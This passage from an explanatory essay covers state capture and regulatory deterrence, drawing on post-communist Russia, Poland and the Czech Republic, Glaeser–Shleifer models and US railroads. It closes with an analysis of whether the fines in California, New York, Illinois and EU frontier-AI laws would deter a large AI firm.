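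Something similar happened in Russia after a new tax law at the end of 1999 restricted the tax breaks that regions could give to individual firms. Tax breaks had made up about a third of all favours. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya found that regions then gave fewer of them, but made up for it with more subsidies, cheap loans, loan guarantees and cheap energy. The number and concentration of favours barely changed. Nobody knows whether firms paid more to bring this about, as the model predicts. Governors may have wanted to keep helping large employers anyway.

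### How market power feeds political power

The model takes the firm's wealth as given. The economist Luigi Zingales, in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), asks where that wealth comes from and argues that market power and political power can each produce the other. A firm with little competition makes large profits, which it can spend on influence. It also needs influence more, since a change in the rules could destroy those profits. If it wins rules that keep rivals out, its profits grow and it can buy more influence. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

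Part of the Russian evidence fits, since regional governments gave more favours to firms with larger output and employment, and to firms in larger business groups. The 1999 survey fits less well, because captors were typically newcomers struggling against established rivals. Stigler's oil refineries also fit poorly, because small ones received more generous import quotas than large ones. Firms can evidently obtain political favours without market power, although market power may be the best way to keep them.

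The argument also assumes that politicians will keep selling favorable rules and that nobody stronger will step in. Khodorkovsky, for example, had the largest fortune in Russia and still went to prison. Zingales accepts that the circle depends on conditions outside the market, such as independent courts and prosecutors, the state of the news media and the rules on campaign finance. The argument is therefore better at explaining why a firm's power tends to grow than at predicting how far it will grow.

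### Why the winners did not ask for the rule of law

The new owners created by Russian privatization did not become a lobby for reliable courts. Many supporters of privatization had expected them to, since people with property usually want to protect it. Two models explain why they didn't.

Konstantin Sonin argues in *Why the rich may favor poor protection of property rights* (2003) that the rich can benefit from weak courts because they can buy their own protection. Guards, lawyers and friendly officials are expensive, but the cost matters less to someone with a lot to protect. When courts are weak, rich owners are fairly safe while smaller owners are not, and the rich can use the same guards, lawyers and officials to take smaller owners' property. Good courts would end this advantage, so the rich oppose them, and the people who would benefit most from good courts have too little influence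 to get them. Because small owners expect to lose what they build, they invest less, and the economy grows slowly.

The survey supports part of this, since property was less secure for the average firm in high-capture countries, although captors there often reported that theirs had become safer. But the newcomers who became captors started with weak protection, so they may have bought their own because they had no alternative. They may not have wanted weak courts at first, and may have lost interest in better ones only once their own property was safe.

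The weak point of Sonin's model is its assumption that private protection works against every serious threat. Guards and friendly judges can protect an owner from a rival businessman, but they offer little protection from a president who controls the prosecutors. An owner who understood this might prefer strong courts after all, although by then it could be too late to create them.

Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz offer a different explanation in *After the Big Bang*. In their model, owners may fail to demand the rule of law even when all of them would be better off under it. Each owner can either build up a company or strip its assets, for example by moving money abroad. Building pays only if courts will later protect the company, which depends on how many other owners support legal reform. An owner who expects little support strips the company now. That owner then has little left for the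 law to protect and may want the lawless period to last longer, so that the stripping can continue. If many owners reason this way, few support reform, as they expected.

In this model, each owner responds sensibly to what the others seem likely to do, so the owners don't have to be unusually greedy or conspire. The model also assumes that demand from owners largely decides whether the rule of law arrives, and Russia's later history casts doubt on that. After 1999 the oligarchs' oil companies invested heavily and raised their output instead of stripping assets. Their owners should then have wanted reliable courts, and some probably did, but Russia didn't get them. The model therefore explains the mid-1990s better than the following decade.

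### When the captors changed but the favours continued

In July 2000 Putin told business leaders that "you have yourselves formed this very state". He then drove some of them into exile, took power away from the regions and barred some of the governors with the worst reputations from running again. If capture depended on these particular oligarchs and governors, it should have declined.

Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya extended the count of regional favours to 2003 and found that capture rose gradually during Yeltsin's first term, then stayed almost unchanged through his second term and Putin's first. In the more captured regions, small businesses and large firms without connections still did worse.

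The winners did change. Firms whose owners had taken part in loans for shares lost influence, as did firms owned by regional governments, while firms owned by the federal government became the most successful at obtaining favours. Capture also shifted between regions. The correlation between regions' capture scores in 1996–1999 and in 2000–2003 was only 0.25, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. Some of this shift may be chance, since a few new laws could change a region's score a lot, but it suggests that capture was not confined to the same few places.

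These figures cover only regional favours, so they can't show how much influence the oligarchs lost in Moscow, where they had made their largest gains. They also stop in 2003, the year Khodorkovsky was arrested. Still, they count against the idea that capture lasts only because the same firms keep getting stronger. The favours continued after some of the most powerful recipients had lost their influence, because officials could still write laws for individual firms and other firms were ready to replace the old recipients.

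## Why did some post-communist countries keep control when others lost it?

Poland, Hungary, Slovenia and Estonia left communism at about the same time as Russia, and also had to create private owners and rewrite most of their laws within a few years. Yet by 1999, firms there reported much less state capture than firms in Russia. The evidence suggests that the people who gained from reform were a greater danger to it than the people it hurt, such as pensioners and laid-off workers. Many economists had expected reform to fail where governments gave in to the people it hurt.

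### Why early winners wanted reform to stop

In the early 1990s, most advisers to reformers assumed that closing factories and freeing prices would hurt people at once, while the benefits would take years. Economists call this pattern the J-curve, after a graph that dips before it rises. The advisers also thought angry voters might remove the reformers before the benefits arrived, so reformers seemed to need protection from voters.

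Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that governments instead needed protection from the early winners of reform. Partial reform frees some parts of an economy and leaves others under state control, and well-placed people can profit from the gap. Suppose a trader has a licence to export 100,000 tonnes of oil a year. The state fixes the domestic price at $20 a tonne and the world price is $120, so the trader makes $10 million a year before costs. The trader welcomed the opening of foreign trade, but freeing the domestic price would eliminate the $10 million, and the trader's share of a healthier economy would be tiny by comparison. The trader therefore has a strong reason to fight the next reform, while the millions who would benefit each have only a weak reason to support it.

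Such winners rarely wanted communism back, and they supported some reforms. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee (2000), in *Political Economy of Stalled Reforms*, describe how powerful groups in Russia and elsewhere first lived on subsidies and cheap credit, which added to inflation. By 1995 some of them controlled large banks and wanted tight monetary policy, because they could lend to the government at high interest rates. They also welcomed privatization, since they could buy state assets cheaply. But they opposed open competition and impartial courts. A government could therefore make progress on inflation and privatization while losing control of the new owners.

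Hellman left out six countries affected by war and divided the rest into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and the entry of private firms. The most radical reformers had the mildest slump, although under the J-curve they should have had the deepest. Countries that stopped partway did worse than countries that had hardly started. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, also rose most in the two intermediate groups.

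| Group | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate reformers | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate reformers | 57% | 53% |
| Slow reformers | 72% | 30% |

Reform went further in countries where leaders were less secure. Up to the end of 1995, on average, countries in the two groups that had reformed most replaced their chief executive a little over three and a half times, and countries in the other two groups no more than once. Poland had seven prime ministers and three presidents between 1990 and 1997. Voters voted out reform governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, but reform scores then fell in only two of them, and only slightly. Reform also went further in countries with stronger political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and in those with broader coalition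 governments (0.72).

Hellman warned that these patterns don't prove cause. An economy that collapsed for other reasons might have stalled reform, and painful reforms might have brought governments down. He also noted that other economists found no direct link between the extent of reform and the loss of output after accounting for other differences between countries, although they didn't test whether the middle groups did worst. He couldn't measure how much power the winners had, so he used political rights and coalition size as rough signs of how many other people had a say.

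### Slantchev's test of the two models

*The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev, 2005) tested both models on 25 countries with data up to 1999. Slantchev judged reform by its results, using inflation and real GDP per person compared with 1987, and adjusted for war, foreign investment, starting income and trade with the European Union (EU). The figures in the table are his predictions for an otherwise typical country.

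| | J-curve model expects | Partial-reform model expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More democracy | Worse results | Better results | Better: inflation of about 55% in a democracy and over 110% in an authoritarian state; output losses of under 24% and about 32% |
| Longer-serving leaders | Better results | Worse results | Better, but the effect was strong only in authoritarian states |
| Higher unemployment | Worse results | No prediction | Better: lower inflation and smaller output losses |

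The democracy result supports Hellman, and the unemployment result contradicts the J-curve. The result for leaders' time in office fits the J-curve, but Slantchev gives it little weight because the J-curve model predicts that unstable governments do the most harm in democracies, where they made little difference. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that frequent changes of government are in themselves good for reform. In his simulations, authoritarian states also did somewhat better on inflation when unemployment reached 20 percent, although the effect of unemployment on inflation in democracies was too uncertain to rely on.

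Inflation was lower under broad coalitions. The model predicted inflation of 42 percent under a four-party government and 88 percent under a one-party government. This may be because a small group finds it harder to make a private deal with four parties than with one. Coalition size had no clear effect on economic growth.

Slantchev concluded that the evidence overwhelmingly favored the partial-reform model. That conclusion seems too strong. He thought the winners' influence was nearly impossible to measure and left it out of his test. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that angry voters were the main threat, but only indirect reason to blame the winners.

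### How Poland and the Czech Republic policed their stock markets

Poland and the Czech Republic were both democracies that reformed quickly, and surveys in the mid-1990s rated their courts about equally. The Czech Republic was richer. But *Coase Versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) shows that they regulated their new stock markets very differently.

Poland's 1991 law created an independent securities commission. To sell shares to the public, a company needed the commission's permission and a published prospectus, and it then had to report its finances monthly. Investors had to disclose their holdings when they passed 10 percent of a company and again at several higher levels, and anyone who gained more than half the votes had to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The commission could inspect brokerage firms and withdraw their licences without going to court. A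 firm could appeal, but then the firm, rather than the regulator, had to wait for the slow courts.

The Czech securities law, in force from 1993, left supervision to an office in the finance ministry. That office could also issue licences and fines, but it had much less information. Companies needed no prospectus and reported their results once a year, large shareholders could stay anonymous, and investors could trade shares outside the exchange at any price.

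To explain why these details matter, Glaeser and colleagues model an official who must decide whether to investigate suspects. Suppose four suspects in ten are guilty, the official values a just decision at 10 points, and the effort of investigating a suspect subtracts 4.5 points. Letting everyone go is the right decision six times in ten, so it is worth 6 points on average. Investigating always leads to the right decision but leaves only 5.5 points after subtracting the effort, so the official lets everyone go.

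A career reward of 2 points for each penalty raises the value of investigating to 6.3 points, which makes it the best choice. A reward of 5 points is too large, because punishing everyone without investigating is then worth 9 points and investigating only 7.5. Disclosure rules avoid this danger. If they reduce the points deducted for investigating to 3, investigating is worth 7 points even without a career reward. Poland did both, by giving one body the sole job of policing the market and by making companies hand over the information it needed.

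Czech minority shareholders suffered from a form of theft known as tunnelling. Investment funds had acquired large stakes in companies during voucher privatization. In a typical scheme, the managers of a fund and of a company it partly owned secretly set up a new firm together. The fund sold its shares in the company to the new firm below the market price, which cheated the fund's investors. The company then sold assets or goods to the new firm too cheaply, which cheated the company's other shareholders. Much of this was legal, and regulators did very little to stop it.

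Poland had scandals too, but its commission acted on them. When Poland privatized Bank Śląski, one of its largest banks, in 1994, the bank's brokerage arm favoured insiders in allocating the shares. The commission revoked the brokerage's licence over the finance ministry's objections. The Czech regulator could hardly have done the same, because it was an office of the finance ministry.

The number of companies listed in Prague fell from 1,698 in 1995 to 283 in 1998, while the number in Warsaw rose from 65 to 218. The Czech fall is weak evidence by itself, because voucher privatization had listed many companies whose shares hardly ever traded. New share issues are a better measure of whether investors trusted the market. From 1991 to 1998, 136 private companies held initial public offerings in Warsaw, in addition to 50 that the state was privatizing. None did so in Prague. Companies raised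 about $2.5 billion through public issues in Warsaw between 1996 and 1998 and nothing in Prague, although the Czech figures leave out sales of new shares to existing shareholders.

Poland's economy also grew faster, which would have encouraged share issues under any rules. Glaeser and colleagues therefore looked at Hungary, whose rules were stricter than the Czech ones and looser than the Polish ones. Its results also fell in between, with five new private companies listed by 1998. Three countries are a very small sample, but Poland and the Czech Republic are unusually well matched, and the tunnelling schemes depended directly on gaps in Czech law.

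Nobody seems to have paid for those gaps. The investment funds apparently didn't lobby over the law, and the government held back from regulating because it believed in free markets. Václav Klaus, the finance minister and later prime minister, said one only had to "apply the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago". A state can evidently lose control of powerful firms without being captured, if it gives nobody the means to supervise them. The Czech government began to tighten the rules in 1996 and created an independent commission in 1998, but by then many shareholders had lost their money.

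### Did mass privatization weaken the state?

The Czech and Russian voucher programmes were mass privatizations, in which many state firms were transferred at once. Hamm, King and Stuckler (2012), in *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries*, argue that mass privatization damaged the state. Governments immediately lost the profits of the firms they gave away. The new owners were too scattered to supervise managers, so many firms did badly, turned to barter and stopped paying their taxes. Governments then had less money to pay the officials who were supposed to police these firms, and badly paid officials were easier to bribe.

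They compared countries between 1990 and 2000 and counted a country as a mass privatizer if its programme covered at least a quarter of its large firms. Government spending was about 20 percent lower in these countries, and GDP per person more than 16 percent lower, after allowing for other differences. Firms' answers in the 1999 survey fit this account. In mass-privatizing countries, privatized firms with domestic owners were 78 percent more likely than state firms to use barter and 56 percent more likely to have overdue taxes.

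Hamm and colleagues tested the objection that weak states may have chosen mass privatization because they couldn't manage anything slower, and found no sign that weaker states were more likely to choose it. But the effect on government spending appeared only in the former Soviet Union, and spending shows how much money a state has rather than how well it governs. The survey also didn't record how each firm had been privatized, so the researchers had to treat every domestically owned privatized firm in these countries as a product of mass privatization.

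Other economists reached the opposite conclusion about growth. *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) covered 23 countries from 1990 to 2003 and found that mass privatization had a positive effect on growth, while other methods had no significant effect. Its suggested explanation is that mass privatization quickly cut the links between firms and the state. The extra years include more of the recovery, but they may not explain the disagreement, since Hamm and colleagues say that a longer period didn't change their results.

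King and Stuckler linked mass privatization to higher death rates. In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach found that this link did not hold up when they recalculated the measure of mass privatization or allowed for a short delay before policies took effect. Their criticism concerns deaths, so it doesn't refute the later work on state capacity, but it shows how much such comparisons can depend on how researchers classify a few countries.

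There is more agreement that privatization works better under a capable state. In *Helping Hand or Grabbing Hand*, Brown, Earle and Gehlbach (2009) compared Russian regions and found that privatization raised firms' productivity more where the regional bureaucracy was larger. They attribute this to better support for business and less corruption. The comparison is useful because the regions shared a national privatization programme, but it doesn't show whether the programme weakened the bureaucracies.

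A country could reform quickly in some areas and slowly in others, which is often missed in the argument over speed. Poland freed most of its economy in January 1990 but took the rest of the decade to privatize its large firms. The Czech Republic privatized its large firms much faster and left their new managers almost unsupervised. Whether supervision kept up with privatization seems to have mattered more than how fast a country moved.

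### Which political conditions helped

Strong civil liberties are among the explanations with the clearest evidence. Hellman and Kaufmann found that, at any given pace of economic reform, capture was much lower in countries with stronger civil liberties. Comparing countries at the same pace matters because Belarus and Uzbekistan, which had hardly reformed, had little capture despite having few liberties. Where people can publish, organize and protest, firms face more competition for influence over politicians. But capture may also weaken civil liberties, since firms that have captured a state can help restrict the press and the opposition.

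Competition between parties may also help, because a government that expects to lose the next election has an interest in independent courts and watchdogs. Without them, its rivals could turn the state against it. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse, among others, has stressed the importance of a strong opposition. However, she and Keith Darden have suggested that democracy and economic reform may go together only because both have deeper historical causes. If so, holding more elections would do less good than one would expect from the correlation.

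A strong opposition can also do harm if it wants to overturn the economic system. Frye's *Building States and Markets After Communism* measures polarization by how far the president or prime minister and the largest opposition party disagree on economic policy. When the two sides are far apart, firms expect the next government to reverse today's policies, so they invest less. The government then collects less tax and has less to spend on pensions and public wages, so it tries to keep power by giving producers tax breaks and cheap state property instead. In Poland, the former Communists had become social democrats who accepted a market economy, so a change of government was not very threatening. In Russia, President Yeltsin faced Communists who might have undone his reforms.

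Frye tested this argument on 25 countries between 1990 and 2004. Polarization was higher where incomes were more unequal, and it is hard to tell which caused the other. His measure of polarization starts with the first election before each country's reforms, so the reforms can't have caused its initial level. His argument also fills a gap in Hellman's, which explains why reforms stall but not why some politicians started them.

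The prospect of joining the EU, a popular explanation, can't have been enough for a country to keep control, even though applicants had to meet conditions on democracy and markets. Bulgaria, Romania, Latvia and Slovakia all later joined, but they were in the high-capture group in 1999, and tunnelling flourished in the Czech Republic, another future member. Slantchev found that trade with the EU had no clear effect on growth, but trade is a poor measure of the prospect of membership. He suspects that the EU helped mainly by insisting on democracy, which would appear in his analysis as an effect of democracy itself.

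Starting conditions mattered too. Many of the countries that fell behind had spent longer under communism and lay farther from Western Europe. In Slantchev's analysis, countries that had been richer before the transition grew more, but were no better at controlling inflation. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee think that the influence of starting conditions fades with time, and that a bad start may have hurt countries partly by letting powerful groups take over policy. Their example of recovery is Bulgaria, where voters elected a reform government after an economic crisis in 1996. In their view, that government forced such groups to obey the rules. Judging by the 1999 survey, this view was too optimistic, or at least premature.

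The table lists these conditions, starting with those that have the best evidence.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strong civil liberties | Hellman and Kaufmann: much less capture at any given pace of reform | Moderate; a consistent pattern, but the cause could run both ways |
| Competitive elections and broad coalitions | Hellman: both go with further reform. Slantchev: democracies had lower inflation and smaller output losses | Moderate; neither measured the winners' power |
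| An independent regulator with good information | Glaeser and colleagues: Polish investors fared better than Czech ones, with Hungary in between | Moderate for protecting shareholders; only three countries |
| A capable state before privatization | Brown and colleagues: privatization worked better in Russian regions with larger bureaucracies | Moderate for productivity; indirect for control of firms |
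| An opposition that accepts the basic economic system | Frye: polarization weakens the benefits of democracy | Limited to moderate; hard to separate from inequality |
| Favourable starting conditions | Slantchev: richer countries grew more | Moderate for growth; weak for capture |
| Avoiding mass privatization | Hamm and colleagues: lower state spending and output after mass privatization | Disputed; another study found faster growth |
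| The prospect of EU membership | Several future members still had high capture in 1999 | Weak as an explanation by itself |

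## When do penalties stop deterring a powerful firm?

Poland's securities commission could withdraw a brokerage's licence, a threat no broker could ignore. A regulator that can only impose fines has a harder task. A fine deters a firm when the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the firm gains from the violation. If a chemical company saves $10 million by leaving out a safety system and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it.

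The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that governments could save on investigations by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. If Halden had a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting caught, a fine of just over $1 billion would deter it equally well. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains why such schemes rarely work. A firm facing a ruinous fine will spend heavily to avoid paying it. It can delay the case for years, attack the reputation of the official in charge, fund the official's political opponents or bribe someone.

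Suppose Halden can defeat any case against it for $30 million. It will never pay a fine larger than that, so raising the fine above $30 million has no extra effect. If p is the chance of getting caught, F the fine, X the cost of defeating the case and G the gain from the violation, Halden complies only when p × F and p × X are both greater than G. In this case p × X is only $6 million, less than G, so Halden leaves out the safety system however large the fine is. The government would do better to inspect more often. If it caught Halden half the time, p × X would be $15 million, and a fine of $25 million would be enough to make Halden comply.

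### Why large firms defeat courts first

Glaeser and Shleifer use this idea to compare courts with regulators. In their model, a firm of size S can take a precaution that costs C per unit of size and lowers the chance of an accident from P₁ to P₂. The government can choose among three systems, each with a different minimum fine.

| System | When the firm pays | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|---|
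| Strict liability | After any accident it causes | SC/(P₁ − P₂) |
| Negligence | After an accident, if it skipped the precaution | SC/P₁ |
| Regulation | When an inspector finds that it skipped the precaution | SC/p |

Regulation needs a smaller fine than a negligence rule or strict liability, because an inspector can find a missing safety device without waiting for an accident. Each of the three systems fails once its smallest workable fine exceeds X. If X/S is below C/p, all three fail, and the best policy is to do nothing. If X/S is between C/p and C/P₁, only regulation works. Above C/P₁, a negligence rule also works, and above C/(P₁ − P₂), strict liability does too.

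For example, suppose the precaution costs $1 million per unit of size and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 10 to 2 percent. Suppose also that inspectors catch half of all violations and that defeating a case costs $20 million.

| Size of firm | Fine needed under regulation ($ million) | Under negligence ($ million) | Under strict liability ($ million) | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
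| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12.5 | All three |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 18 | 22.5 | Regulation and negligence |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 62.5 | Regulation only |
| 20 | 40 | 200 | 250 | Nothing |

Regulation can also waste money. Some firms have accidents that the precaution can't prevent, and an inspector who can't tell which firms these are makes every firm pay for the precaution. If a fifth of all firms are like this, regulation in this example is worthwhile only when an accident does more than $15.6 million of damage per unit of size. Strict liability avoids this waste, so in the model courts are the better choice wherever firms can't defeat them. The published version, *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), also includes the option of combining lawsuits with regulation.

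The model's timing is a weak point. Glaeser and Shleifer describe X as an investment made before any accident, but they compare it with the whole fine, which makes sense only if the firm pays X after it gets caught. A firm that had to build its influence in advance would compare the cost with the fines it expected, and very large fines would look more useful. Real firms spend on influence both before an accident and after getting caught. A company that already employs lobbyists and lawyers for other purposes can fight one more case cheaply, so its X may be quite low.

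The advice to do nothing also assumes that X can't change. Glaeser and Shleifer support it with Russia's anti-monopoly commission, which the government set up in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. The commission couldn't stand up to large enterprises, so it made lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their power in local markets. Many of these firms had to pay bribes to get off the lists. The commission did harm, but a government in this position could try to make its officials harder to defeat instead of doing nothing.

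### American railroads and trusts before 1914

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans harmed by a business had to sue it. This worked well enough while firms were small. A large but incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917 there were 278 firms with assets above $20 million, and railroads and factories were killing and injuring people on a scale earlier courts had never faced.

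Large firms could afford better lawyers and longer delays, and some of them bribed judges, juries and legislators. When the financiers Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, Gould won by bribing more New York legislators than Vanderbilt did and paying them more. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing.

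A firm that defeats the courts pays the same amount, X, whatever its size, so a larger firm pays less per unit of harm. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that some railroad systems and trusts (combinations of companies under common control) may have formed partly to gain this advantage.

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. In 1906, it gave the commission power over railroad rates and passed laws on food, medicines and meat inspection. Other reforms fit the model too. Hiring civil servants on merit weakened the party machines through which businesses chose judges, and so raised X. Breaking up trusts such as Standard Oil reduced S.

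The model explains why regulation might have worked better than lawsuits, but it explains the timing of the main reforms less well, because firms had outgrown the courts years, possibly decades, earlier. Glaeser and Shleifer think reform had to wait until enough voters worked for corporations, lived in cities or depended on railroads. Much of their evidence about corrupt courts comes from campaigning journalists and politicians who wanted more regulation, including Woodrow Wilson. Stigler showed that regulators can lose their independence too. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to this theory, argues that firms can subvert both courts and regulators, so neither is always the better choice.

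### When officials face threats as well as bribes

In the Glaeser–Shleifer model, X, the amount a firm must spend to subvert enforcement, depends on how much pressure an official can bear. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) shows why threats can make X very low. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead", refers to the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels offered judges. The model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns, which a company is far more likely to use.

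An official in the model accepts a bribe if it makes up for the drawbacks of doing the favour, such as the risk of prison or a bad conscience. A threat lets the firm offer a smaller bribe, because refusing would now hurt the official too. Suppose an official would do the favour for $10,000 if the firm made no threats. If the firm also threatens a smear campaign that would do the official harm equivalent to $8,000, a bribe of $2,000 is enough.

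The firm has to carry out its threat only against the official who refuses. If doing so costs $5,000, five attempts cost $13,000 and produce four favours, or $3,250 per favour. Without threats, a favour had to be worth at least $10,000 to the firm to justify the bribe, so threats make it profitable to corrupt officials for much less valuable favours.

Officials who are afraid accept smaller bribes, so small payments may be a sign of strong pressure. This makes capture harder to measure by tracking payments. Threats also make public office less attractive to able people, because officials are worse off whether they accept a bribe or refuse it.

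Dal Bó and colleagues offer examples rather than a statistical test. In 2002, during Argentina's banking crisis, banks could easily start legal actions against the officials who regulated them. The central bank's president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because the central bank couldn't attract good candidates. He resigned when Congress refused. Immunity also protects corrupt officials, and in their model it reduces corruption only where courts are weak.

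Better pay is another common remedy. In *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italy, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that better-paid local politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminals also attacked them more often. Officials who stop taking bribes therefore need protection from the people who used to bribe them. The improvement in prevention came from serving politicians changing their behavior rather than from better candidates, which gives little support to the claim that pay and threats work by changing who enters politics.

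### What four AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most capable AI models, which they define by the amount of computation used in training. The main duties apply to developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws mainly address catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The table draws on the laws themselves and on a law firm's comparison of the state laws, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

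| Law | Start | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and register every two years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
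| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 for an annual disclosure statement; January 2028 for the framework and audits | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York; also $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 for duties; August 2026 for fines | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

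The state laws punish a firm for failing to publish a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. In the Glaeser–Shleifer model, this counts as regulation because the state doesn't have to wait for a disaster before it acts. But the chance of getting caught varies greatly by duty. Anyone can see that a document is missing from a website, but only a few employees may know that a firm skipped a safety test.

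Illinois's audits should help with this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

A firm can also legally escape a demanding framework by changing it. In Illinois, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is much easier than defeating a regulator. Higher fines for breaking a framework would give firms more reason to promise less in the first place.

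The American fines were much larger in earlier versions of the laws. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier California bill set penalties at up to 10 percent of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90 percent in 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the governor had pressed for lower penalties.

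These cuts don't prove that AI firms captured the legislatures. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the industry caused the cuts. The coalition supporting SB 53 also included AI safety groups as well as the AI firm Anthropic.

### What the fines would cost a leading AI firm

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a firm just above the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for any larger firm. Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI laboratory DeepMind, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. The table also includes a hypothetical AI firm with revenue of $20 billion.

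| Annual revenue | $1 million fine as a share of revenue | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | €15 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | $600 million |
| $400 billion (Alphabet) | 0.00025% | $12 billion |

Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), written by lawyers, calls the $1 million ceiling on state fines high and likely to encourage firms to comply. That is plausible for duties that cost little, such as publishing a report or notifying the state of an incident, but much less plausible when compliance means delaying a valuable product.

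Suppose the invented firm could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of testing that its framework requires. Even if it were certain to get caught, a $1 million fine would leave it $49 million better off. It would not need to bribe or threaten anyone, because it could easily afford the fine. Several violations would cost more, but none of the three state laws specifies in its section on fines how to count violations. To fine this firm 1 percent of its revenue, New York would have to prove 68 violations.

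The EU fine could deter the firm, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $600 million has an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the gain. But the firm would have reason to fight a fine that large. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to hear the provider before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These are proper safeguards, but they also give a rich firm time and opportunities to resist. If the firm could defeat the case by spending $200 million, its expected cost would fall to $20 million and it would skip the tests. An audit that raised the chance of detection to one in three would restore deterrence without a larger fine.

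An order to stop a release could cost the firm as much as the largest EU fine. If the firm expected a new model to bring in $4 billion a year, a three-month delay would put up to $1 billion of sales at risk. The actual loss would be smaller because many customers would keep using the firm's older models.

A firm can usually keep selling while it appeals against a fine, but if a regulator orders its model off the market, it loses money every week the case continues. Delay then puts pressure on the firm, which gives the regulator an advantage. The Polish securities commission had the same advantage when it withdrew a licence.

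The EU already has a power of this kind. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a requirement in practice, because a provider that refuses faces a fine. But that fine has the same 3 percent ceiling, so a firm that expected to earn more than the fine by keeping its model on sale might still refuse. The state laws' sections on fines contain no power to stop a release, and broader powers to block training or release are still proposals.

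### Do reputation, lawsuits and contracts deter more?

A firm that faces only small fines might still be deterred from breaking the law if doing so would harm it much more in other ways. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that AI firms could also lose their users' goodwill if they violate the law.

The threat of a damaged reputation deters a firm most when the people at risk are its customers. Users who get bad medical advice from a chatbot can switch to another one. The catastrophic risks that the state laws cover often fall on people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and who therefore can't take their business elsewhere. Users who disapprove of the danger may still prefer the best model.

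Lawsuits can be far more expensive than fines. Glaeser and Shleifer note that by the end of the twentieth century American juries were awarding damages so large that some corporations wanted regulation as protection. But New York and Illinois don't let private people sue over violations of their AI laws. California's law lets employees sue if their firm punishes them for reporting dangers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Anyone else who is harmed would mostly have to sue under ordinary law and show that the model caused the harm. New York's *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026) expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

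Lawsuits also require the largest payments, so firms have the most reason to fight them. A firm can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster could cost $100 billion and the firm is worth $30 billion, the owners have too little reason to prevent the last $70 billion of damage. A company as rich as Alphabet could pay for much larger disasters, but it could also afford a much longer fight in court.

Contracts may be more effective than fines, at least for firms that depend on a few large customers. A bank or government department can make compliance with safety laws a condition of its contract, and losing a $100 million contract hurts a firm far more than a $1 million fine. The customer can often end the contract without waiting for a trial. But the customer will mainly protect its own interests, and it has to learn about the violation before it can act.

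A small fine could help deter a powerful firm because it comes with an official finding that customers, insurers and courts can use. The firm might fight a $1 million case as hard as a much larger one to avoid that finding.

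## How does control of information weaken the other checks?

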